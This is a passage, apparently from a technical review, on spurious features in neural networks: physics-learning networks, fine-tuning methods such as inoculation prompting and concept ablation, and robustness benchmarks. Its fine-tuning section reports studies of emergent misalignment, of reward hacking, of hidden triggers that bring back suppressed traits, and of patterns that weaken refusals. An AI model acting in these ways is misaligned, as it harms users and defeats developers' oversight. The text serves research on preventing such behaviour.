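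A third change encourages temporal consistency by training the network to predict how its representation of a planet changes from one time step to the next, given how far the planet moved. Christou and colleagues then fine-tuned the networks with 25 true force vectors per orbit, much as Vafa and colleagues had done. They measured the cosine of the angle between the predicted and true force directions, which is 1 for a perfect match. With relative coordinates and the temporal loss, the average over 16 orbits was 0.54, against 0.34 for the ordinary network. This is a clear improvement but still far from Newton's law. The result also comes from a single pretraining run, and direction is the easier part of the law because the force always points towards the star, whatever the masses.

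Following physics more closely did not always make the networks' predictions more accurate. Adding the temporal loss to the network with the geometric component made angular momentum more stable but raised the position error from 0.06 to 0.14 AU².

A suitable architecture may not be enough either. A convolutional network can exactly represent the rules of a cellular automaton, which are simple rules that update a grid of cells at every step. But in *Why Do Conventional World Models Fail to Learn Cellular Automata?* (2026), a standard convolutional network that received the whole grid and all eight past frames completed only 18.9% of new simulations correctly, and training it for five times as long made no difference. The paper addresses this by building in a link between each observed situation and what followed it. This is another form of temporal locality, but unlike a two-position context,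 it lets the network keep the earlier history.

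## Controlling what language models learn in fine-tuning

A spurious feature in text can be a single word, which plays the same role as the background in Waterbirds. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) built a training set of restaurant reviews in which every review that mentioned ambiance had a sentiment score of 3 or 4, and every other review had a score of 0, 1 or 2. A language model fine-tuned on these reviews can get close to the right score without using the customer's opinion of the meal.

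### Sentence patterns tied to a subject

Grammar can be a spurious feature too. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues, 2025) studied syntactic templates, sequences of parts of speech that recur in the training data. In one example, a model correctly answered "France" to "Where is Paris located?" and gave the same answer to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", which follows the same template but has no meaning.

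For a controlled test, they fine-tuned OLMo 2, a family of open language models, on 21,606 sentences stating facts from Wikipedia. Each kind of fact, such as a person's occupation or a book's author, had its own sentence pattern. The wording was deliberately neutral ("is generally understood to have a fundamental association with"), so that it gave no hint of the subject. They then tested the models on each fact with its own pattern and with a pattern from another subject area, changing the words in several ways. The accuracies of the model with 13 billion parameters, in per cent, were:

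| Wording | Own pattern | Pattern from another subject |
|---|---|---|
| As in training | 94 | 40 |
| Synonyms | 93 | 42 |
| Antonyms | 93 | 56 |
| Random words, same parts of speech | 13 | 24 |
| Paraphrase with a different structure | 84 | 50 |

Replacing words with their antonyms made almost no difference, but switching to another subject's pattern lowered accuracy by up to 54 points. A model that had only memorised which names go together would have done well with either pattern. The models with 1 and 7 billion parameters also lost 51 and 41 points on the original wording, so size did not prevent the drop. Random words did lower accuracy, so the pattern alone was not enough. Some reliance on the pattern is reasonable here, because the wording is so vague that little else indicates which fact the sentence is about.

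Shaib and colleagues found similar drops in models they had not trained. In a test that used synonyms, GPT-4o classified the sentiment of short texts with 69% accuracy on familiar patterns and 36% on unfamiliar ones. This evidence is weaker because they could not confirm that GPT-4o had trained on the dataset, and they counted a pattern as familiar if the model answered correctly with its original wording. Any model that is sensitive to wording would show a gap under that definition. They also found that patterns borrowed from other tasks could weaken a model's refusals of harmful requests.

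### When narrow data teach a broad lesson

Emergent misalignment occurs when a model fine-tuned on a narrow kind of bad example, such as insecure code, also gives harmful or hostile answers on unrelated subjects. The training data fit both a narrow lesson (write insecure code) and a broader one (behave badly in general), and the model learns some of the broader lesson.

Harmless examples can also cause emergent misalignment. In a separate paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) produced it by training a model to express unpopular tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos. They attribute the misalignment to the model treating the examples as a sign of ill intent.

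Balancing groups helps little with this kind of data, because there is no minority group to give more weight to if every example supports both lessons. A developer can instead add examples that separate the two lessons, or change how the model trains on the examples it has.

### Ablating a concept during training

Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning (CAFT), which Casademunt and colleagues introduced in 2025, takes the second approach. The developer first looks for candidate directions in the model's activations, using either principal components (the directions along which activations vary most) or the features of a sparse autoencoder. Someone then judges which of them stand for concepts the model should not learn from. During fine-tuning, the method projects those directions out of the activations:

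h′ = h − VVᵀh

Here h is the vector of activations, and the columns of V are the unwanted directions, each of length one and at right angles to the others. After training, the model runs without the projection. SHIFT also relies on someone to judge which features are unwanted, but it ablates them in a model that has already learned the shortcut.

The projection removes the gradient that would train earlier layers to write more of the unwanted concept, because changes along V no longer affect the output. It also removes the gradient that would train later layers to read the concept, because the activations along V are always zero. The errors that the concept would have removed continue to drive the learning of other concepts, which is the reverse of gradient starvation.

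Suppose a model's score for an answer is w₁ times an intended feature plus w₂ times an unwanted one. The intended feature has strength 1 and the unwanted one strength 3, and both indicate the right answer in every training example. Both weights start at zero. Ten steps of gradient descent with cross-entropy loss and a step size of 1 give:

| Training | w₁ | w₂ | Score on training examples | Score if the unwanted feature is reversed |
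|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.55 | 1.64 | 5.5 | −4.4 |
| With the unwanted feature ablated | 2.26 | 0 | 2.3 | 2.3 |

In ordinary training, the first step alone brings the score to 5, leaving almost no error for the intended feature to correct. With ablation, the model can reduce the error only through the intended feature, and it still answers correctly when the unwanted feature points to the wrong answer.

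In this example, w₂ is zero when training ends, so removing the projection has no effect. A real model may have used the concept before fine-tuning, in which case it will use it again once the projection is removed. CAFT can therefore stop fine-tuning from strengthening a concept, but it does not erase the concept. Like every ablation, it also depends on finding directions that represent the concept well.

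In *Inoculation Adapters*, Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026) tested CAFT against several alternatives in nine setups, using five model families. In each setup, the training data showed a desired trait and an undesired one together, such as answers in French that also gave reckless advice about extreme sports. On average, CAFT offered a worse trade-off between keeping the desired trait and suppressing the undesired one than the best alternatives. The result is not decisive, because the confidence intervals were wide and Riché and colleagues were testing CAFT against a method of their own. The more successful methods did roughly the opposite of CAFT, supplying the undesired trait during training.

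### Asking for the unwanted trait

Inoculation prompting, which two groups published in October 2025, is the simplest of these methods. The developer fine-tunes the model as usual on training examples with an added instruction to show the unwanted trait, then leaves the instruction out when the model is in use.

Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on maths questions whose answers were all in Spanish and in capital letters. Ordinary fine-tuning taught it both traits. When every training example included the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered general questions in English, still often in capitals. An instruction about capitals had the reverse effect.

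The proposed explanation is that the instruction makes the trait unsurprising, which leaves the model with little reason to change. With cross-entropy loss, the push towards an outcome is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives it. These are made-up values for the first training step:

| Instruction | p(Spanish) | Push towards Spanish | p(capitals) | Push towards capitals |
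|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| "You always speak in Spanish" | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

Tan and colleagues tested this idea by first teaching a smaller model that a persona named Alice writes in capitals and one named Bob writes in Spanish. An instruction that depended on this association worked as an inoculation only after the model had learned it.

The same instruction, "You are a malicious, evil assistant", substantially reduced emergent misalignment in models trained on insecure code, reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored) or unpopular tastes. The models still learned the narrow behaviour. Wording mattered, since an instruction that described a coding assistant without mentioning errors did not reduce emergent misalignment from insecure code. Riché and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues in which inoculation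 reduced emergent misalignment from reward hacking by 75–90% in a company's production training.

#### The reversed-correlation test

The restaurant-review test is the closest to the image experiments. Wichers and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on the skewed reviews, then tested it on reviews where mentions of ambiance went with low scores, so a model that relied on the word would do badly. During training, they used an inoculation prompt to instruct the model to give higher scores to reviews that mention ambiance. The best of six prompts restored most of the accuracy lost to the spurious correlation. Specific prompts worked better than vague ones, and prompts that named the wrong concept, such as food or shoe size, worked much worse.

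The training prompts in this experiment included tags listing the concepts in each review, which made the correlation easy to find. Wichers and colleagues repeated the experiment without tags, using food as the spurious concept, and inoculation again did significantly better than the alternatives they tried.

#### Choosing a prompt

If the explanation is right, the best prompts should be those that bring out the trait most strongly before training. Wichers and colleagues measured the correlation between how strongly a prompt did this and how well it worked, and found 0.90 for the restaurant reviews, 0.69 for toxic replies on Reddit, and 0.57 for both reward hacking in the model Mixtral and sycophancy (agreeing with users when they are wrong). A correlation of 0.57 explains only about a third of the variation, so the rule is more useful for rejecting bad prompts than for finding the best one.

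One result does not fit the explanation well. Before fine-tuning, no prompt tested made Qwen 2, a base model with no training in following instructions, cheat on coding tests. Yet fine-tuning with two of the four prompts produced models that wrote more correct solutions than the original, even though all the training examples were cheats. Small changes in wording could also make a large difference. For sycophancy, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better than the same sentence beginning with "Respond".

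Reducing an unwanted trait does not always strengthen the wanted one. *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* tested 16 prompts, each in two positions, on a rebuilt version of the maths task in which users propose wrong answers. Prompts placed after the user's message reduced agreement with those answers by 20.9 points on average. But the models properly corrected the user in fewer than 0.6% of responses in every condition. They mostly refused, gave no usable answer, or appeared to disagree and then kept the user's mistake. Wichers and colleagues had measured how often the model confirmed a wrong answer, which improves in all of these cases even though the model does not correct the user.

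### Adding the trait's direction

A developer can also supply the trait through the activations. A persona vector is a concept direction for a character trait, such as sycophancy. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes it as the usual difference between average activations, taken from the layer where adding it has the strongest effect. Preventative steering, which Runjin Chen and colleagues proposed in 2025, adds this vector during fine-tuning and removes it afterwards:

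h′ = h + αv

where v is the vector and α sets its strength. CAFT and steering both weaken the push to learn the trait, but CAFT makes learning it useless, whereas steering makes it unnecessary.

In the experiments of *Shifting the Gradient* (2026), steering worked less consistently than prompting. On one small model, Qwen3-4B, steering reduced the score for a "pirate" trait from 95.2 to 2.5 but left the score for hallucination, the invention of facts, almost unchanged (99.2 to 98.5), while an inoculation prompt reduced it to 56.3. Steering usually shifts the first training gradient away from the trait, as the theory predicts, but the size of that shift did not reliably indicate how well the defence worked.

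Riché and colleagues train an inoculation adapter, a small set of extra weights, on data that show only the unwanted trait. They then freeze this adapter and attach it to the network to supply the trait while a second adapter trains on the task. After training, they discard the first adapter. In their basic version, a random adapter of the same size had almost no effect, so the benefit comes from the trait and not from the disturbance to training.

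Adapters are most useful for traits that no prompt can bring out. In one test, Riché and colleagues trained a model on French answers encoded with a letter-shifting cipher that was new to the model. They wanted it to learn French but not the cipher. An inoculation prompt could not make the model use the cipher and did not prevent the model from learning it. The adapters prevented the model from learning the cipher, and it still learned to answer in ordinary French, although its training data contained no unencoded French. Across all nine setups, the basic adapter suppressed unwanted traits strongly but kept less of the desired traits than prompting or steering did.

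### Traits tied to the training prompt

An inoculated model may also behave well without the instruction because it has learned to show all the traits it picked up in training only when the instruction is present. Riché and Warncke (2026) call this conditionalization in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*. In that case, the instruction has itself become a spurious feature, since it accompanied every training example, and removing it would suppress both wanted and unwanted traits.

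They tested this in seven setups from the two original papers, several with variants. In one kind of control, they replaced the inoculation prompt with an irrelevant statement, such as "Venus is the only planet that spins clockwise". If inoculation worked only by making the trait unsurprising, such statements should have no effect. The irrelevant statements suppressed some traits moderately or strongly in five of the seven setups. They made the traits generalise more in the Spanish and capitals setup, and the results in the coding setup were inconclusive.

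In another test, Riché and Warncke replaced the single inoculation prompt with many rephrasings, often thousands, so that the model could not tie its behaviour to one fixed string. This usually brought back some of the wanted trait, which the fixed prompt had suppressed, but in most setups it also brought back the unwanted trait. With reward hacking, rephrasing removed most of the prompt's effect on emergent misalignment. Rephrasing brought back the wanted trait without the unwanted one in only a few pairs of traits, such as French and capitals.

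These experiments used one random seed per result and fairly weak models, and Riché and Warncke do not claim that conditionalization explains the whole effect. Wichers and colleagues' results are good evidence that it does not. Irrelevant prompts did much worse than inoculation prompts in their experiments too, and on the restaurant reviews the inoculated model was much more accurate than the original model. If everything it learned had depended on the prompt, its accuracy would have fallen back to the original model's when the prompt was removed.

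Conditionalization also leaves a risk that ordinary tests can miss. Riché and colleagues found that an inoculated model could show the unwanted trait again when a prompt resembled the training prompt. Prompts that negated it ("You are not a malicious, evil assistant"), copied its structure or shared its keywords all triggered the trait. The basic inoculation adapter created no new triggers of this kind in three setups, probably because nothing in the deployed model's input corresponds to the discarded adapter. Versions of the adapter that kept more of the desired trait did create some.

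#### A few clean examples

A model trained only with the inoculation prompt has no examples of how to behave without it. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (Dymkiewicz, Farrelly et al., 2026) therefore proposes stratified inoculation, which requires a small set of clean examples that show the desired trait without the undesired one. The clean examples get varied ordinary prompts, including neutral, unrelated and negated ones, and all other examples get the inoculation prompt. In the main experiments, clean examples made up 5% of the data, and repeating them raised their share of the training positions to 25%.

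This is close to upweighting a minority group, since only the clean examples contain the desired trait without the undesired one. Unlike plain reweighting, the varied prompts also show that the desired trait should persist when nobody asks for the undesired one.

In all six setups, models trained with stratified inoculation showed the undesired trait less often under prompts that did not request it than models trained with ordinary inoculation. They also kept more of the desired trait on average. To check whether repetition fully explained the improvement, Dymkiewicz and colleagues used the same repeated examples with ordinary inoculation. That helped, but the stratified version was still better on both measures. It also produced less emergent misalignment in all three setups with harmful advice.

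Mistakenly treating an example with the undesired trait as clean made the trait appear much more often, whereas mistakenly inoculating a clean example did little harm. It is therefore safer to leave doubtful examples out of the clean set. The set can be small, since repetition reduced the trait even with a clean set of 1%. But the researchers made the clean and mixed versions of each answer themselves and introduced errors at random. A real classifier might consistently miss the subtlest examples of the trait and put them in the clean set.

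Anyone can also still elicit the trait by using the inoculation prompt. Replacing half of the inoculated answers with clean ones roughly halved this effect.

### What the developer must know beforehand

| Method | What the developer needs | Main weakness found so far |
|---|---|---|
| CAFT | Candidate directions and someone who can recognise the unwanted ones | Worse average trade-off in Riché and colleagues' comparison |
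| Inoculation prompting | A description that makes the model show the trait | Ties wanted traits to the prompt, and similar prompts can bring back unwanted ones |
| Stratified inoculation | The same, plus a few examples known to be free of the trait | Sensitive to mixed examples in the clean set |
| Preventative steering | A direction computed from activations with and without the trait | Little effect on hallucination |
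| Inoculation adapter | Separate data that show only the unwanted trait | Keeps less of the desired trait |

All of these methods except CAFT require the developer to name the unwanted trait before training. Alex Mallen, a co-author of Wichers and colleagues' paper, notes that the paper's best fine-tuning prompts were quite specific and assumed the developer knew how the model would cheat. Tan and colleagues' "malicious, evil assistant" prompt seems to need less knowledge, since it worked on three different datasets. However, Riché and Warncke found that a general prompt like this did not work on insecure code in their weaker models. The prompt that worked described the insecure code itself, and they suspect it worked partly because it left the model nothing to learn.

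Riché and colleagues' adapters worked about as well when they learned the unwanted trait from unrelated conversations as from the task's own questions. One adapter could therefore serve several tasks, so the need for a separate dataset is less of a burden.

With CAFT, the developer can look through candidate concepts without having one in mind, so it is the only method in the table that could reveal an unexpected spurious feature. Someone must still recognise the feature as spurious. On the restaurant reviews, a person who found a direction for "ambiance" might well keep it, because ambiance is a good reason to like a restaurant.

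## How robustness to spurious features is measured

Researchers judge most of the repairs described so far by worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy on any combination of label and spurious feature. In the standard evaluation, they choose the groups, train networks with each method, select one network per method using validation data, and report its accuracy on the worst group of a test set. Each of these four steps can make a method look better than it is.

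### Choosing groups and training networks

Researchers can form groups only from labelled features. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* notes that a good score then shows that the network avoids those particular shortcuts, but not that it uses features relevant to the task.

A dataset divided into groups can also have several problems at once. In *Change is Hard*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained over 10,000 networks to compare 20 methods on 12 datasets. They distinguish spurious correlations from class imbalance (one label is rarer), attribute imbalance (one background is rarer, for instance) and attributes that never appear in training. Waterbirds has the first three, so a method can raise its score there just by balancing the classes. When no group labels were available, the methods consistently beat ordinary training only on datasets dominated by spurious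 correlations or class imbalance.

Pretraining on larger and more varied image collections consistently raised worst-group accuracy in Yang and colleagues' experiments, so two papers' results may differ because their experiments started from different pretrained networks.

### Selecting a model

Many methods that train without group labels still use them in the validation data, to choose settings and decide when to stop training. Idrissi and colleagues' results showed how much this matters, with drops of 10 to 16 points when they chose by average accuracy instead. Yang and colleagues compared rules for deciding when to stop. The table shows how many points of worst-group accuracy two of these rules lost, compared with stopping at the best possible moment:

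| Dataset | Classes imbalanced | Stop at best overall accuracy | Stop at best worst-class accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CheXpert (X-rays) | yes | 30.9 | 0.4 |
| MIMICNotes (clinical notes) | yes | 19.9 | 0.1 |
| CelebA | yes | 18.6 | 5.0 |
| CivilComments | yes | 13.7 | 3.2 |
| MIMIC-CXR (X-rays) | no | 5.1 | 0.9 |
| MetaShift (cats and dogs) | no | 1.9 | 1.5 |
| Average | | 15.0 | 1.8 |

Worst-class accuracy is a network's accuracy on the label it does worst on, so computing it doesn't require group labels. Yang and colleagues conclude that group labels may be unnecessary for validation if models are selected by a good rule, such as worst-class accuracy. But selecting by worst-class accuracy helps most when the classes are imbalanced, and it hardly helps on MetaShift, where the only problem is a spurious correlation.

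The rule can fail, as in this made-up example. Two classes are equally common, and 95% of each class is in its majority group. In both classes, network A correctly classifies 100% of the majority group and 20% of the minority group, while network B correctly classifies 95% and 85%. A's accuracy on each class is 96.0% and B's is 94.5%, so the rule selects A, even though A's worst-group accuracy is 65 percentage points lower than B's.

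When neither the training nor the validation data had group labels, Just Train Twice averaged 60.1% accuracy on the worst group across the 12 datasets, compared with 59.9% for ordinary training. DFR had the highest average, 66.2%.

### Reporting the worst group

The worst group is often small, which makes its accuracy imprecise. If a network has an accuracy of p on n examples drawn at random, the standard error is

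SE = √(p(1 − p)/n).

With 50 examples and an accuracy of 80%, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2/50) = 0.057, or about 6 points, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 69% to 91%. At the same accuracy, the standard error is 1.6 points for the 642 test images in each of Waterbirds' smaller groups. The 40% false-positive rate in Kauffmann and colleagues' X-ray study is based on 25 negative scans, so its standard error is about 10 points.

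If two methods make independent errors on 50 images each, the standard error of the difference in their accuracy is 8 percentage points. Testing both on the same images usually makes the comparison more precise, because both tend to fail on the same hard images. Averaging over several training runs does not remove the uncertainty that comes from having so few images, since every run is tested on the same 50.

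Taking the minimum also biases the estimate downward. Suppose a network's true accuracy is 80% on each of four groups, with 50 test examples per group. The lowest of the four measured accuracies will average about 74%. With 16 groups, it will average about 70%, so the same network looks worse on a dataset with more groups.

Test groups are especially small in NICO++, a collection of photographs. Its 17,483 test images are divided among 360 groups, one for each combination of its 60 classes and 6 attributes, for an average of about 49 images per group. In Yang and colleagues' results, one method scored exactly 25.0% on the worst group in all three training runs, and two scored exactly 33.3%. Such scores suggest that the worst group has only a handful of test images.

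Even a precise worst-group accuracy can hide a cost. Yang and colleagues found that it was negatively correlated with worst-case precision, the lowest share of correct answers among the network's predictions of any one class. As a made-up example, take 1,000 patients of whom 50 are ill:

| Network | Ill patients found | False alarms | Accuracy on ill | Accuracy on healthy | Precision for "ill" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
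| A | 30 | 20 | 60% | 98% | 60% |
| B | 45 | 135 | 90% | 86% | 25% |

B raises worst-group accuracy from 60% to 86%, but three out of four of its alarms are false. Whether B is better depends on how harmful a missed illness is compared with a false alarm.

### When benchmarks disagree

Some benchmarks rank methods differently, which suggests that they don't measure the same ability. *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun, 2024) compared the rankings in Yang and colleagues' published results. Scores on Waterbirds were only mildly correlated with scores on CelebA, and were negatively correlated with scores on NICO++. DFR, the best method on Waterbirds, was the second worst on NICO++.

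I would not give much weight to DFR's fall, because so few images seem to determine the NICO++ scores. DFR came first on both datasets in Yang and colleagues' results without group labels. LISA, which blends training images, was the best method on Waterbirds in Bell and colleagues' own runs.

Bell and colleagues propose three criteria for a valid benchmark. Ordinary training should do much worse on some groups than on others. Different methods should get different worst-group scores. And the benchmark should agree most with benchmarks that pose a similar problem. To measure that similarity, they define the difficulty due to the spurious correlation as

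K = log [ P(labels of worst group | reweighted network) / P(labels of worst group | ordinary network) ].

The reweighted network comes from training that gives every group equal weight. For a single image to which it assigns a probability of 0.8 for the right label, and the ordinary network 0.2, the log ratio is log 4 = 1.4. K is near zero if reweighting makes no difference. The last column below measures how quickly agreement with other benchmarks falls as their K values move apart, and higher is better:

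| Benchmark | K | Spread between groups | Spread between methods | Agreement with similar benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 1.32 | 12.7 | 5.3 | 0.41 |
| CelebA | 2.39 | 23.6 | 13.9 | 0.34 |
| CheXpert | 1.35 | 31.5 | 22.9 | 0.33 |
| CivilComments | 1.00 | 19.4 | 8.1 | 0.30 |
| MetaShift | 0.18 | 9.8 | 3.0 | 0.15 |
| ImageNetBG | −0.01 | 0.7 | 2.2 | 0.03 |
| MultiNLI | −0.15 | 10.8 | 10.9 | −0.04 |

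ImageNetBG, which tests ImageNet classifiers on changed backgrounds, fails all three criteria, and MultiNLI fails the third. MultiNLI's failure affects the earlier comparison of Group DRO with simple balancing, because Group DRO's whole advantage there came from MultiNLI.

The third criterion is the least secure because it rests on comparisons among a few datasets and because K depends on how well reweighting works. A low K could mean that the spurious feature does little harm, or that reweighting failed to correct it. Bell and colleagues partly address this ambiguity by showing that K hardly changes when they use Group DRO instead.

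They advise practitioners to calculate K for their own data and use the method that did best on the benchmark with the nearest value. On six of the eight datasets they tested, this did better than choosing the method with the best average over all benchmarks, and on the other two it did worse. The advice is sensible, but its measured benefit so far is small, with a mean gain of only about a third of a point.

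### Several shortcuts at once

Waterbirds has one planted shortcut, but real images often contain several. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2023) introduced UrbanCars, a dataset with two. Each image shows a car on an urban or country background, with an object such as a fire hydrant or a cow beside it. The task is to tell urban cars, such as sedans, from country cars, such as trucks. In training, the background and the object each independently match the car's class in 95% of images, so both match in 90.25% and neither matches in 0.25%.

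The researchers report how far accuracy falls from its average on data like the training set when one or both features are uncommon for the car. Subtracting those gaps gives the following accuracies, in per cent:

| Method | Average | Background uncommon | Object uncommon | Both uncommon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 97.6 | 82.3 | 86.4 | 28.4 |
| Subsampling, both labels | 71.1 | 66.4 | 70.8 | 64.8 |
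| Subsampling, background labels only | 92.6 | 93.9 | 56.2 | 56.8 |
| Subsampling, object labels only | 93.1 | 32.9 | 95.6 | 30.7 |
| Last Layer Ensemble | 96.7 | 94.6 | 94.0 | 90.8 |

Subsampling with object labels removes the gap for uncommon objects but widens the gap for uncommon backgrounds from about 15 points to 60. Accuracy still rises slightly on images where both the object and the background are uncommon, so looking only at that group, usually the worst, would show a small improvement and miss a 49-point fall elsewhere. Gaps can also mislead, as when subsampling with both labels produces small gaps largely because its average accuracy is so low.

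Methods that guess the groups also reduced one gap while widening the other. Li and colleagues found that an ordinarily trained network relied mainly on the background after one epoch and about equally on both shortcuts after two. When its first network was stopped after one epoch, Just Train Twice reduced the background gap to 8.1 points but widened the object gap from 11.2 to 13.3. Stopping after two epochs reduced the object gap to 5.3 but widened the background gap to 23.3.

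Last Layer Ensemble trains a separate last layer on each kind of edited image, and another layer that predicts how to combine these last layers. It needs no group labels, but the developer must know which kinds of shortcut exist and how to edit them. *MiMu* (2025) proposes a later method for several shortcuts, but still describes the effects of their interaction as unknown.

#### Losing support from the other shortcut

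Li and colleagues interpret the wider gaps as increased reliance on the remaining shortcut. Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, shows that a gap can widen without any such increase. In this linear model, each feature adds its strength to the score for the right answer if it agrees with the label, and subtracts it if it disagrees. A positive total gives the right answer. Suppose the core feature has strength 1, the background 2 and a watermark 1.5:

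| Image | No repair | Background repaired | Both repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both agree | 4.5 | 2.5 | 1 |
| Background disagrees | 0.5 | 2.5 | 1 |
| Watermark disagrees | 1.5 | −0.5 | 1 |
| Both disagree | −2.5 | −0.5 | 1 |

Removing a network's reliance on the background can make it misclassify images whose watermark points to the wrong class. The watermark's influence has not changed, but the background had been outweighing it on those images. Worst-group accuracy cannot detect these new errors, because the lowest total evidence for the correct class in any group never falls as more features are repaired.

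Alavi tested this on a version of Waterbirds with watermarks. Making the network ignore the background raised worst-group accuracy from 66.5% to 93.4%, but lowered accuracy on images with a misleading watermark from 97.3% to 93.5%. In a harder test with eight shortcuts, making the network ignore four of them lowered accuracy by 42.4 points on images where only the other four were misleading. These results come from a single-author preprint whose proofs and experiments relied heavily on AI tools, so independent checks would be useful, but the basic mechanism is easy to verify by hand.

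### Pretrained models and borrowed benchmarks

Whether a feature is spurious depends on the training data. Waterbirds tests for a correlation in its own training images. CLIP can classify the test images "zero-shot", meaning without further training on Waterbirds, by matching them to descriptions such as "a photo of a landbird". A high zero-shot score may therefore only mean that CLIP's training data had different correlations.

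A classifier trained on CLIP's representations can pick up correlations from the dataset used to train it. *Spuriosity Rankings* (2022) measured robustness by comparing a model's accuracy on images with few spurious cues to the accuracy predicted from its results on images with many. By this measure, CLIP became significantly less robust when a linear classifier was trained on its representations using ImageNet. *From What to How* (2025) likewise found that zero-shot CLIP was more robust to spurious correlations than linear classifiers, but it was much worse at handling ambiguous words ("crane" as bird or machine) and text in images.

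Some shortcuts exist in both ImageNet and web-collected training data. Li and colleagues noticed that many ImageNet pictures of cartons carry a Chinese watermark, so they added a similar watermark to every test image. A ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 76.1% to 49.4%, while zero-shot CLIP models lost only 4 to 5 points. But the watermark also raised the CLIP models' accuracy on cartons by 12 to 16 points. Carton pictures in LAION, a web collection used to train some CLIP models, have watermarks too.

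#### CounterAnimal

*A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features* introduced CounterAnimal, a benchmark designed to test CLIP. It consists of natural photographs of animals, divided into a "common" set with usual backgrounds and a "counter" set with unusual ones. According to *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025), every CLIP model in the original comparison scored more than 5 points lower on the counter set than on the common set.

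Later work disputes how much of this gap comes from the background. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* used a method that separates the animal from its background before classifying it. For two large CLIP models, the gaps stayed at around 10 and 6 points, so the gap does not measure only reliance on the background. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) masked parts of the images and attributed the errors to viewpoint, the animal's size in the picture and confusion between similar species. Photographs of an animal in an unusual place may also differ in these ways.

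#### Recent models and the choice of prompt

Published scores vary widely, even within the CLIP model family. *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022) reports a worst-group accuracy of 70.1% for CLIP on Waterbirds, while *SAGE* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports between 27.5% and 41.0% for three CLIP models. Prompt wording may explain part of the difference. For each image, SAGE tries many descriptions and keeps those that separate the classes most clearly. This alone raised one model's worst-group accuracy from 27.6% to 47.8%, and the average over five models from 36.7% to 44.9%.

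These scores leave plenty of room for improvement, but they come from older models such as CLIP, which dates from 2021. *From What to How* found that larger CLIP models did better, which gives some reason to expect progress. There do not seem to be comparable worst-group results for the vision-language models released in 2025 and 2026, so it is unknown how well those models do on these tests.

### Tests of behaviour and tests of representation

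Worst-group accuracy and edited images test a network's outputs, while probes and distances between activations test its internal representation. Outputs can improve because the representation is better or because the classifier makes better use of the same representation.

Yang and colleagues separated the effects of the classifier and the representation by balancing the training data for only one of them at a time. On datasets with spurious correlations, balancing the classifier's data raised worst-group accuracy by 8.1 points, while balancing the representation's data lowered it by 0.3. On datasets with attribute imbalance, only balancing the representation's data helped, by 1.1 points. Most of the reported progress on spurious correlations may therefore leave the representation unchanged.

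Retraining only the last layer can help show whether a failure lies in that layer or in the representation beneath it. On the watermarked Waterbirds images, Alavi reached a worst-group accuracy of 95.7% this way, compared with 98.2% for retraining the whole network, so the pretrained representation already contained usable information about the birds. For a network trained from scratch to tell cats from dogs in images with four shortcuts, the figures were 19.0% for the last layer and 71.3% for the whole network, so its representation contained hardly any usable information about the animals.

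### What a claim about a domain concept needs

To show that a network has learned a domain concept and uses it, a researcher needs evidence of three kinds:

1. The concept can be read from the representation. The probe should be tested on examples where the concept and the suspected spurious feature disagree, or it may be reading the spurious feature.
2. Changing the concept in the representation changes the output in the expected direction and by about the expected amount, and changing a random direction by as much does not. This also guards against leakage, where a concept's score carries other information.
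3. The result holds on data where the spurious feature is absent and on data where it is reversed.

The second test should measure changes in scores as well as answers. In Alavi's experiment with eight shortcuts, changing one rarely changed the answer because the others outweighed it. A test that counted changed answers found no shortcuts in three of five runs, while one that measured changes in the score found all eight.

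The third test needs images where the shortcut is reversed as well as images where it is absent, because the absent case alone is too easy. Kirichenko and colleagues' network, trained without minority images, recognised birds well against grey but often failed when the background was misleading. The reversed group also has to be large enough to give a precise estimate of accuracy. At an accuracy of 80%, a standard error of 2 percentage points requires 400 examples. If there are several known shortcuts, the test should include images that reverse each one separately and images that reverse them all together.

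The evidence that the two-position orbit network learned force meets only the first condition of this standard. Meeting the others would require the intervention on force described earlier and a test on orbits that no ellipse fits, such as those of a planet pulled by two stars.
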